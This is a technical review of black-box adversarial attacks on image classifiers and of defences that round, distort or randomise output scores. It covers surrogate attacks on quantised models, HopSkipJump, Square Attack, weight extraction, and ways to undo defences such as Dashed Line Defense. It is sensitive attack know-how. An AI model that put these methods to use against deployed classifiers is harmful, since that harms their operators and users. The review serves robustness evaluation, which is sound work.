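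On person detection, PGD lowered accuracy by 10.4 points and FGSM by 12.7, leaving it above 73%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with only two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attack has to change an image more to cross it. But Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack images changed each pixel value by only 0.004 and reduced their int-8 person detector's accuracy to 2.2%. If the two detectors are similar, a small change would have been enough to cross the boundary, and the attacks were weak because the surrogate approximated that boundary poorly. The surrogate classified only 70% to 72% of test images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the target. It agreed with the target on about 80% of images, but with two roughly balanced classes, random guessing would give about 50% agreement.

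### Comparing the surrogate with direct attacks

Huckelberry and colleagues report that their surrogate attack beat every score-based attack on the int-8 CIFAR-10 model by more than 20 points. It lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, while the best score-based attack, Square Attack with a Euclidean limit, lowered it by 19.7. The figures for the score-based attacks come from Costa and Pinto, who used different limits. Square Attack with a per-pixel limit lowered accuracy by only 5.2 points, but it could change each pixel value by at most 0.015, about half the surrogate attack's 0.031. ZOO used few queries and probably an unsuitable probe step. A fair comparison would run all the attacks on the same model with the same limits.

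The evidence that the surrogate saves queries is more convincing. The surrogate needs 50,000 queries in total, however many images the attacker crafts. Square Attack with a Euclidean limit used up to 2,000 per image, and at that rate the surrogate uses fewer queries once the attacker crafts more than 25 images. Huckelberry and colleagues calculated that querying for 1,000 images on the slowest of three microcontroller boards would take 3.4 hours with the surrogate and 135.6 hours with Square Attack.

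They also describe their attack as specific to quantised hardware, but their results do not support this. PGD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 44.6 points on the float-32 model and 47.3 points on the int-8 model. With 1,000 test images, that difference could easily be due to chance. On person detection, PGD did slightly better against float-32 and FGSM slightly better against int-8. These results also give little support to Huang and colleagues' claim that surrogate attacks often succeed more against quantised models than against full-precision ones. The surrogate attack worked about equally well at both precisions, and only the direct score-based attacks got much worse at 8 bits.

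### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Costa and Pinto found that images crafted on a float-32 model transfer poorly to integer models. Huckelberry and colleagues later found that their images worked equally well on both, and they present this as a contradiction. However, the two studies made different comparisons. Costa and Pinto crafted their images on the float-32 model itself, so the attack worked best there. Huckelberry and colleagues used images from a separate surrogate, so the attack had no such advantage on either version of the target.

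The size of the changes also matters. In Costa and Pinto's tests, attacks that made the smallest possible changes, such as DeepFool, transferred poorly to int-8. AutoAttack and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with changes of about 0.01 per pixel value transferred well, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.8% and 5.6%. The surrogate attack, with changes of up to eight levels, is closer to these two than to DeepFool.

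Costa and Pinto also attribute the poor transfer partly to misaligned gradients. They converted the integer models back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the original. The cosine similarity was 0.99 on coffee plants but 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and person detection, even at 16 bits. Zero similarity means that the gradients are unrelated, which is hard to believe when 16-bit rounding barely changes the model. It also conflicts with AutoAttack's success, since an attack that follows unrelated gradients should not transfer with changes of one level. Rehman and Shafique measured 0.998 for an 8-bit model rounded after training. Costa and Pinto's models may have been so confident that many of the computed gradients were exactly zero, in which case software often reports a similarity of zero.

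## Attacks that do not rely on small output changes

A model that returns only a label has the coarsest possible staircase output, with no levels between "cat" and "dog". Two nearby queries return the same label unless a class boundary runs between them, so almost every finite difference is zero. These zero differences are not evidence of robustness. Label-only attacks have fooled such models since 2017, and with enough queries their changes to the image are nearly as small as those of white-box attacks. The attacker either queries points far enough apart for the label to change or uses many labels to measure something that varies smoothly.

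### Giving a step function a slope

Gaussian smoothing replaces a function f by its average over random perturbations of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)]

Here u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the perturbation. Even if f jumps, the average changes gradually, because moving x slightly changes the share of perturbed points that land beyond the jump. Ilyas and colleagues derive its gradient without differentiating f. If z = x + σu is the perturbed point, the average is an integral over all z, weighted by a bell curve p centred on x:

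f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z)·p(z) dz, with p(z) proportional to exp(−|z − x|²/2σ²)

Now x appears only in the weight p, which is smooth. Differentiating the weight with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)·u]/σ

Subtracting a constant from f doesn't change this result, because u averages to zero, but a well-chosen constant reduces the noise. Averaging the formula over u and −u gives the NES estimate, with σ as the probe step.

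Suppose the toy model returns only its label. It predicts "cat" at x = 0.5 and switches to another class below about x = 0.478, a distance D of 0.022. Let f be 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise. The average of f is then the probability of staying on the "cat" side, and its slope is φ(D/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The last column below gives the number of queries needed to reduce the typical error to 10% of this slope, if the attacker subtracts f(x) = 1 from each result.

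| σ | Queries that change the label | Slope of the average | Queries for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | practically none | practically 0 | out of reach |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 3.5 | 7,300 |
| 0.022 | 16% | 11 | 580 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 3.9 | 230 |

With NES's usual step of σ = 0.001, the boundary is 22σ away, so the attacker never sees the label change. The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the boundary.

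The widest perturbation needs the fewest queries here only because the toy model has a single boundary. In general, a large σ biases the estimate, because it averages the output over a wide region instead of the neighbourhood of x. Suppose the misclassified region below 0.478 is a thin strip that ends at 0.47, and another misclassified region begins at 0.55. With σ = 0.02, the average falls towards the strip. With σ = 0.1, the strip has little effect and the average falls towards 0.55, which is outside the usual budget of 8/255. A moderately large σ did no harm on full-precision networks in Hayes's tests, where NES needed a median of 14,815 queries with a step of 0.01 and 20,222 with a step of 0.0001.

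The estimate needs many more queries for images, because the perturbation also changes thousands of irrelevant pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance σ from a flat boundary, it takes about 8,300 queries to bring the random part of the estimate down to the length of the true gradient. The boundary also has to stay flat over the range of the noise, which is unlikely. If the boundary is 0.2 away in Euclidean distance, the best σ is 0.2 for every pixel value, which moves the image by about 11. At a boundary, about half of the perturbed points change the label however small σ is, so most label-only attacks start there.

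### Working along the decision boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual search. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and brings it closer to the original:

1. Take a random step that keeps the distance from the original the same, and query the label.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if its label is wrong too.
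3. Adjust the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, as one would expect along a nearly flat boundary.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller changes to the input than the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) attributed this to running the white-box attack with a single value of its constant c. When they searched for the best c, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached an average distance of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the Boundary Attack after about 220,000 queries.

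Ilyas and colleagues kept finite differences but applied them to a new score. Their label-only attack adds random noise of up to 0.001 per pixel value to 50 copies of an image, and the score is the fraction of copies that receive the target label. NES then estimates the gradient of this score. Each estimate uses 50 probes of 50 copies, or 2,500 queries, which explains much of the attack's median of 2.7 million queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images. The noise works like dither, but only next to a decision boundary, because elsewhere all 50 copies get the same label. The attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping the target label.

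Cheng and colleagues instead measure g(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in any direction θ. The label jumps at the boundary, but g usually changes only slightly when the direction does. The attacker finds g by binary search. If the label is correct at a distance of 0.20 and wrong at 0.21, the next query is at 0.205. The result is still rounded, but the attacker controls the rounding, and ten more queries make the quantisation step about 1,000 times smaller.

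The attack then estimates the gradient of g with forward differences, using a step β of 0.005 and averaging over 20 random directions. If the binary search leaves an error of up to e in each distance, each forward difference is off by at most 2e/β, which is 0.004 when e is 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an average distance of 0.145 with about 134,000 queries, slightly better than the Boundary Attack did with 220,000.

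### HopSkipJump and its probe size

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, apply the smoothing formula at the boundary itself. A binary search first finds a misclassified image x very close to the boundary. The attack then queries B random points around it and computes

(1/B)·Σ_b φ(x + δu_b)·u_b

In this formula, φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 otherwise, each u_b is a random unit vector, and δ is the probe size. The average points roughly away from the correctly classified side. The attack moves the image in that direction, then returns to the boundary with another binary search towards the original image.

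The first estimate uses only 100 directions. On a CIFAR-10 image with a locally flat boundary, its cosine similarity to the true direction would be about 0.14. This is poor, but ten times better than a typical random direction. These are the median Euclidean distances that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report for untargeted attacks on one CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
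|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| Cheng and colleagues' attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Choosing δ involves the same compromise as choosing a probe step. If δ is large, the curvature of the boundary biases the estimate. If δ is too small, all the probes fall on the same side of the boundary, because the binary search never lands exactly on it. The attack sets δ to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values.

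δ can be far too small for a model that rounds its input to 8 bits. At a distance of 0.2, δ is 0.000065 for a CIFAR-10 image, spread over all 3,072 values. After rounding, probes would change fewer than one of these values on average, and about half would change none. An attacker would have to enlarge δ, as with ZOO's step.

HopSkipJump can also help distinguish masked gradients from real robustness. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 99% of images against defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients. It succeeded on only 11% against a network trained on adversarial examples, slightly more than the 7.4% that a white-box attack achieved.

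Later attacks use even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating either boundary precisely. If a change of 0.3 alters the label in one direction but not in the other, the first direction is better. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, use a surrogate model's gradients first and switch to HopSkipJump's estimate when these stop helping. With budgets as small as 100 and 250 queries, their attack succeeded about five times as often as earlier label-only attacks, but it needs a surrogate trained for the same task. Without one, sampling around the boundary still takes many queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes HopSkipJump and similar methods as typically requiring substantial query budgets.

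### Tree ensembles

Some models have staircase outputs by design. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single input values, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.3, and returns a constant for each possible set of results. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees, so its score is constant on boxes of input space and jumps at their faces. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined everywhere.

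The distance to the boundary still varies with direction. If a box of misclassified inputs begins where input value i reaches a threshold t, the distance to that face along a unit direction θ is (t − x_i)/θ_i. Suppose an input has two values, both 0.5, and the model errs once the first exceeds 0.6. The boundary is 0.1 away if only the first value changes, and 0.112 away if the second rises by half as much at the same time. A finite difference of these distances therefore correctly shows that raising the second value does not help. However, the distance jumps if a change in direction makes the line miss the box.

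Cheng and colleagues tested their attack on boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model classified 98.09% of MNIST digits correctly. The attack fooled it with images at an average distance of 0.61 from the originals after about 5,100 queries, and 0.55 after 32,000. Against a convolutional network on MNIST, the same attack needed about 126,000 queries to reach an average distance of 1.01. The boosted trees, which have no usable gradients, were therefore easier to fool than the network, although the comparison covers only one model of each kind.

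Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used HopSkipJump to attack a random forest whose input pixels were first turned fully black or white. With a brightness threshold of 0.1, the attack needed 1,000 queries to bring about 96% of its adversarial images within a distance of 3. With a threshold of 0.5, it needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3. The model with the 0.5 threshold seems more robust, because over 91% of MNIST pixels are darker than 0.1 or brighter than 0.9 and so must change by at least 0.4 to cross the threshold. ZOO's tiny probes would measure no change in output almost everywhere on both models, so they would not reveal this difference.

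### Comparing scores without dividing by a step

An attacker who receives scores can use them without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. In the version that limits the change in each pixel value to ε, the attack first adds vertical stripes in which every colour value rises or falls by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to plus or minus ε, and keeps the update only if the margin loss falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

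Each comparison involves a large change to the image, and the attack never divides by a small step, so it does not magnify rounding errors. On ImageNet with ε = 0.05, successful attacks on a ResNet-50 needed an average of 73 queries, compared with 727 for the finite-difference attack from *Prior Convictions*. On another network, the median was one query, because the stripes alone were usually enough.

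SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), searches for the signs of the gradient. It starts from a guess that assigns plus or minus to each pixel value. It flips all the signs and undoes the flip if the result is worse, then does the same for each half of the signs, each quarter and so on. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes up to 8,191 queries, but the attack usually succeeds much earlier. The signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries were enough to make three test networks misclassify about 70% of images.

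Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST networks with two defences known to mask gradients. The table shows the remaining accuracy:

| Attack | Clean Logit Pairing | Logit Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Finite differences (*Prior Convictions*) | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Square Attack | 6.1% | 2.6% |

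One run of Square Attack found nearly all the adversarial examples that 10,000 runs of PGD found. SignHunter did little better than a single run of PGD, so replacing slopes with their signs does not by itself overcome masking.

### Sign estimation on quantised models

Bar and Giryes (2025), in *ZOQO*, adapted sign-based attacks to coarse number formats. Their method makes every probe and update a whole number of quantisation steps, so rounding cannot erase them. It queries the loss at two opposite points and uses only the sign of the difference.

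On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at 8 bits, ZOQO with SignHunter failed on 9% of images, compared with 7% for the same attack at full precision. A simpler attack that changes one pixel value at a time failed on 51%. ZOQO failed on 25% of images when it used random directions instead of SignHunter's search, compared with 20% at full precision.

At 4 bits, SignHunter's failure rate fell to 2%. Bar and Giryes attribute this to lower-precision models being easier to attack. But one 4-bit step is 1/15, or 17/255, which is more than the CIFAR-10 budget of 12/255. If the attack moved pixel values by whole steps, as the method requires, it made larger changes than the full-precision attack was allowed. The 8-bit results do not have this problem.

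The experiments also do not test whether sign estimation works with coarse scores, which is the difficult case. Bar and Giryes rounded the models' weights but calculated the loss in full precision. Rounding the weights does not turn a model's output into a staircase, so the attack could still detect small differences in the loss. The results show only that whole-step probes work on a coarse input grid.

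### When equal scores stop these attacks too

Rounding a single score can make two results equal but never reverses their order. If a margin loss is computed from two separately rounded scores, two results can tie when their true losses differ by at most 2Δ, and their order can reverse when those losses differ by less than Δ.

Square Attack rejects any change that leaves the model's scores the same. Suppose an 8-bit model with two classes reports probabilities in multiples of 1/256 and its top logit leads by 10. A square that cuts the lead to 7 makes progress, but the attack discards it because the reported probabilities are still 1 and 0. The attack can then succeed only if a single square crosses the whole region where the scores stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their attack as unaffected by gradient masking, which is true for misleading gradients but not for identical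 scores. Accepting ties in the score would let the image drift across that region, but without guidance.

SignHunter, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it, undoes a flip only when the loss gets worse, so it keeps flips that leave the loss unchanged. Keeping them doesn't help if every comparison in a full pass is a tie, because each sign then flips the same number of times and the attack ends with its original guess or the exact opposite.

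Label-only attacks avoid this problem because they move the image until the label changes, even if the scores stay flat along the way. This helps to explain why the Boundary Attack did much better than Square Attack on the int-8 CIFAR-10 model. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that an operator could still hinder label-only attacks by limiting queries near the decision boundary or by answering "unknown" when the model is unsure.

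## Rounding or reshaping the scores of full-precision models

An operator can also deliberately make a model's outputs hard to probe by rounding, distorting or randomising the scores just before returning them. The network still computes in full precision and needs no retraining, and most versions of this defence leave the predicted class unchanged. Such defences work well against standard attacks, but often much less well once the attacker knows how the operator alters the scores.

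### Rounding outputs to protect a network's weights

In a 2026 course project at MIT, Noman and colleagues studied output rounding as a defence against an attacker who wants to copy the weights of a ReLU network. Neurons in such a network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so the network is linear within each of many regions of input space. Crossing a boundary between regions switches a neuron on or off, which changes the gradient by a multiple of that neuron's weights. An attacker can therefore learn those weights, up to sign and scale, by measuring the gradient on both sides of the boundary.

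The original method, by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), searches for these boundaries by comparing the output at a midpoint with the average of the outputs at the two ends. It then measures the change in gradient with steps of about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The method depends on output differences of around 10⁻¹¹. Rounding to N bits gives a quantisation step of 2^(1−N). At 32 bits this step is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is large enough to erase such differences. The method succeeded in 8 of 9 runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits.

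Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to measure slopes with much wider probes:

1. Query the network at a starting point and at a distance R on either side of it.
2. If the two outer outputs differ by fewer than 64 levels, multiply R by 4.
3. If the middle output is too far from the average of the outer two, the probe has probably crossed a neuron's boundary, so halve R.
4. Once the probe passes both checks, divide the difference between the outer outputs by 2R.

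With 64 levels, the bound Δ/(2h) limits the error to about 1.5% of the estimate. Where a linear region is too small for 64 levels, the attack uses as few as 4, which allows an error of up to 25%. It collects about 200 changes in gradient along random lines, groups those that point the same way, and fits the last layer to the observed outputs.

The table shows how many runs succeeded. A network labelled 20-10-1 has 20 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output.

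| Network | 20, 24 or 32 bits | 18 bits | 16 bits | 14 bits or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-1 | 3 of 3 at each | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40-20-1 | 3 of 3 at each | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Success here means only that the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about 0.01%.

The attack breaks down because a probe must cross many output levels without leaving its linear region. At 8 bits, 64 levels span a change of 0.5 in the output. More queries do not solve this. On a larger 80-40-1 network, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits, and at 16 bits it still failed after 31.5 million. An operator could also notice so many queries, and Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with query limits.

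The output changes little for honest users. The average relative error is about 10⁻¹⁰ at 32 bits, 0.0005% at 16 bits, 0.1% at 8 bits and a few percent at 4 bits. The 32-bit error is about a million times larger than the rounding noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although Noman and colleagues describe it as below that noise. Few users would notice an error of this size.

The abstract lists 18 bits or fewer as safe, but the discussion lists 16 or fewer. The attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits, which rules out that setting, and in one of six at 16 bits. The discussion also lists 8 bits as safe, but in a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the attack produced a copy with an error of 11% at 8 bits, compared with about 12% at 16 and 32 bits, so rounding hardly affected that run.

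All the networks are tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters, and were trained on random data. The main results use three random seeds per network. The safe bit width for an image classifier could be quite different. Fooling a classifier also requires much less accurate slope estimates than copying it, because many attacks use only the signs of the slopes. A setting that protects the weights may therefore still allow adversarial examples.

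### Slopes that point the wrong way

A rounded score still follows the true score over longer distances, which is why a wide probe works. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence that distorts the score on a much larger scale. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of ZOO.) The defence, AAA, divides the range of the margin loss into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the slope inside each one. If L is the true margin and A is the middle of its interval, the linear version aims to report

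A − (L − A) = 2A − L

Suppose an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4. Both values lie between 0 and 6, so A is 3 and the reported margin rises from 1 to 2. The attacker concludes that the change made things worse. The reported margin drops only when the true margin enters the next interval. When the true margin goes from 6.1 to 5.9, the reported margin falls from 11.9 to 0.1. The reported margin therefore forms a staircase whose steps slope backwards, and a finite difference within one step has the right size but the wrong sign.

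An attacker cannot widen the probe enough to cross 64 levels here, because the margin would have to change by 384 and the label changes long before that.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%, while the same network with linear AAA kept 80.6%. Under NES, accuracy was 12.2% without linear AAA and 86.0% with it. The researchers rounded all images to 8 bits before each query, which may have weakened NES in both cases.

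AAA is also designed to give honest users accurate confidence scores. It adjusts the logits so that the top probability is close to a calibrated value, one that matches how often the model is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94.8%. Individual scores can still be badly wrong. For example, the target for a true margin of 5.9 is 0.1. With two classes, meeting that target would cut the reported confidence from 99.7% to 52%, although the calibration goal partly counteracts this.

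An attacker who knows about the linear version can simply move in the opposite direction. In Chen and colleagues' own test with 100 queries, this lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore also designed a smooth version:

L − 0.7τ · sin(2π(L − A)/τ)

This reverses the slope in about 43% of each interval. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the reported margin falls to 0.2 at a true margin of 4.3, climbs to 5.8 at a true margin of 1.7, and then falls to 0. An attacker who accepts only decreases gets stuck at a true margin of 4.3. Always moving in the opposite direction also fails, lowering accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4% in the same test.

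Alternating between the two directions works better. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, test an attacker that lowers the reported loss until 23 candidates in a row bring no improvement, then raises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. In the example, raising the reported margin can take the true one from 4.3 to 1.7, and lowering it then leads to 0. On RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, this tactic cut accuracy under Square Attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. It can fail because the reported margin rises on both sides of 4.3, so the attacker may go back the way they came. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe the same tactic and report that it raised attack success by more than 35%.

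### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their own defence, DLD, breaks the curve into short pieces. Let B be the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin L, and let t = L − B. With their settings (τ = 6 and h = 0.3), DLD reports one of two values:

upper branch: B + 1.8 + 0.7t

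lower branch: B + 1.8 − 0.3t

The position of L within the interval determines the branch, which switches every 0.12 units of margin. Four nearby margins show the effect:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | upper | 4.39 |

A smaller true margin gives a smaller reported margin on the upper branch but a larger one on the lower branch, so a fall in the reported margin can mean progress or the opposite. An attacker whose current image has a true margin of 4.0 sees every better image in the interval as worse, and can escape only by reaching the next interval in a single step. Trying to raise the loss instead swaps the roles of the two branches.

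Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that chooses the branch at random, taking the upper one with probability p. They assume that the true margin starts at τ or more and that no single step changes it by as much as ε. An attacker who always accepts a lower reported loss, and only then, succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. The exponent is a lower limit on how many accepted images in a row have to land on the upper branch, because a single one on the lower branch traps the attacker. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and ε = 1, the limit is about 3%. If a step can change the margin by up to 3, the limit rises to 50%.

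The guarantee does not cover attackers who sometimes accept a higher loss, so Fu and colleagues tested these by experiment. They ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These are the accuracies for RegNet-Y:

| Attacker's tactic | No defence | AAA, smooth | AAA, linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only a lower loss | 3.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
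| Accept a higher loss half the time | 32.4% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Alternate directions | 6.9% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

Simulated annealing, which accepts most worse images at first and fewer later, was the most effective tactic against DLD on all three networks. It reduced accuracy to 60.9% on WideResNet-50, 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T. But it is a weak attack, since it left the undefended RegNet-Y with 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for ordinary Square Attack. The 66.3% is therefore poor evidence of how well DLD would withstand a strong adapted attack.

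An attacker who knows τ and h can undo DLD completely. Within each interval, the lower branch produces only reported margins up to 1.8 above B, and the upper branch only those from 1.8 to 6 above it. A reported margin of 0.60 must therefore come from the lower branch, and solving 1.8 − 0.3t = 0.60 gives the true margin of 4.0. The attacker can do this for every query and then run an ordinary attack. Fu and colleagues' argument that the attacker cannot tell which branch produced a score holds only while the settings stay secret. None of their four tactics uses this inversion. The smooth version of AAA is harder to invert because several true margins can give the same reported one.

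Fu and colleagues advise against using the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until two different values appear, and the larger must come from the upper branch. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when p is 0.5, but the correct figure is three.

DLD never changes the predicted class, but it can shift the margin by up to τ. With two classes, a true margin of 5.9 becomes 0.03, which lowers the reported confidence from 99.7% to 51%. An operator can reduce the distortion by using the upper branch more often. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the protection weakened only when the upper branch covered more than 90% of each interval.

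### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and DLD choose the reported margin from the true margin alone. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence that also uses the model's gradients. For every query, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) computes the true gradient of the attacker's loss by backpropagation. It then searches for class probabilities that would suggest a gradient pointing as far from the true one as possible. The search must keep the same top class and may change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. GCD adds about 15% to the time per query.

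The calculation treats the altered probabilities as if they came from an ordinary softmax. But a finite difference compares the results of two separate searches, so the slope an attacker measures may differ from the one GCD is designed to produce.

On CIFAR-10, with up to 1,000 queries per image, GCD cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, while the smooth version of AAA cut it to 43.4%. The success rate of the finite-difference attack from *Prior Convictions* fell from 98.0% to 28.1% with GCD and 38.1% with AAA. AAA did better against Square Attack on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, where the attack succeeded on 26.7% of images with AAA and 33.8% with GCD.

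Javeri and colleagues attribute GCD's success to the lasting angle between the suggested and true directions. Over ten CIFAR-10 images, this angle averaged 25° to 28° during an attack, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. But a small step 28° away from the best direction still makes 88% as much progress as one straight along it, since cos 28° is 0.88, so the angle alone seems too small to explain the results. Sudden differences between separately optimised outputs may matter more, especially for Square Attack, which only compares losses. Javeri and colleagues caution that their measurements do not establish the cause.

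GCD distorts the scores more than the other defences tested. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes in probability for each image summed to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from some classes to others. The average was 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random logit scaling. GCD's maximum was 1.25, and even its average exceeds its limit of 0.5. One likely reason is that GCD rescales the probabilities to sum to one after the search has applied the limit.

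The researchers also tested two adapted attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten outputs gave a success rate of 24.0%, and alternating directions gave 30.1%. Both are below the 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack, assuming the same perturbation limit. This is not surprising. GCD is deterministic, so repeating a query returns the same output, and alternating directions is a response to AAA rather than GCD. A convincing test would need an attack designed for GCD.

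### Random noise and repeated queries

An operator can instead hide the slopes in noise. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, and Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, add a normally distributed random number to each class probability. If its standard deviation is σ, the typical error in the slope of one probability is

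σ/(√2 · h)

With σ = 0.01 and ZOO's probe step of 0.0001, the error is about 71. The error falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so averaging 100 repeats of each query cuts it only to 7.1. A probe step of 0.05 cuts it to 0.14 without any repeats. Averaging reduces this noise, but it would take far too many queries at ZOO's step. This helps explain why ZOO still failed when Khan and colleagues averaged up to 100 samples.

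They also argue that averaging can never remove the error completely, because ZOO takes the logarithm of each probability and the logarithm of a noisy number is wrong on average. But if an attacker averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, this error shrinks as the number of repeats grows.

Attacks that probe all pixels at once produce larger output changes and so withstand more noise. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.01 lowered the success rate of NES from 100% to 73% and the *Prior Convictions* attack's rate from 92% to 58%. With σ = 0.1, the rates fell to 2% and 7%.

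Park and colleagues found that averaging can overcome even much stronger noise. When they replaced ZOO's usual optimiser, Adam, with Newton's method, which also estimates curvature, the attack succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 despite noise with σ = 1. Using a larger step helped ZOO only slightly in their tests, but those tests used σ = 0.1, where even a step of 0.05 leaves an error of 1.4.

Noise can also change the predicted class for honest users. If the top two probabilities differ by δ, the noise reverses their order with probability Φ(−δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this is 24%. Both papers divide by 2σ² instead of σ√2, which would give less than one in a million for the same values. If σ is 0.01 instead, the true probability is negligible.

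Dashtbani and colleagues avoid such errors by multiplying all logits by the same random factor, which preserves their order. A true margin of 5 might appear as 3 in one query and 40 in the next. However, an attacker can cancel the factor by dividing the margin by another difference between logits, such as the lead over the third class. If the leads over the second and third classes are 5 and 8, their ratio is 0.625 whatever the factor. An attacker who receives enough precise probabilities can compute this ratio without repeating any queries.

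Random rounding has a similar weakness. It returns one of the two nearest levels, with probabilities that depend on where the true score lies between them. Noman and colleagues point out that repeated queries then reveal the expected score. The randomness acts as dither, so an attacker who repeats queries can learn more than they could under ordinary rounding.

### Why label-only attacks still work

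DLD, GCD and random logit scaling never change the top class, and AAA almost never does. Ordinary rounding can change it only if the top two scores become equal. A label-only attack chooses each query using only the labels it has already received, so if the defence leaves the labels unchanged, the attack sends the same queries and ends with the same image. The decision boundary is also unchanged, so the nearest misclassified image is no further away. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the labels is also unaffected.

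Chen and colleagues accept that AAA does not stop label-only attacks but consider them too slow to be a serious threat. They ran one such attack, RamBoAttack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries. With a Euclidean limit of 1.5, it left 94.1% accuracy, while Square Attack left 0.3%. With a limit of 2.5, RamBoAttack left only 10.4%. AAA hardly changes the labels, so RamBoAttack should do about as well against the defended network, where Square Attack left 63.5% at the same limit. This makes the label-only attack the better choice against AAA at that limit.

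RamBoAttack also makes label-only attacks look slower than they are. On another CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump got much closer to the original images in only 1,000 queries.

Noise that changes labels can disrupt these attacks, but the attacker can repeat each query and use the most common label. This takes the most queries near the decision boundary, where two classes have almost equal scores.
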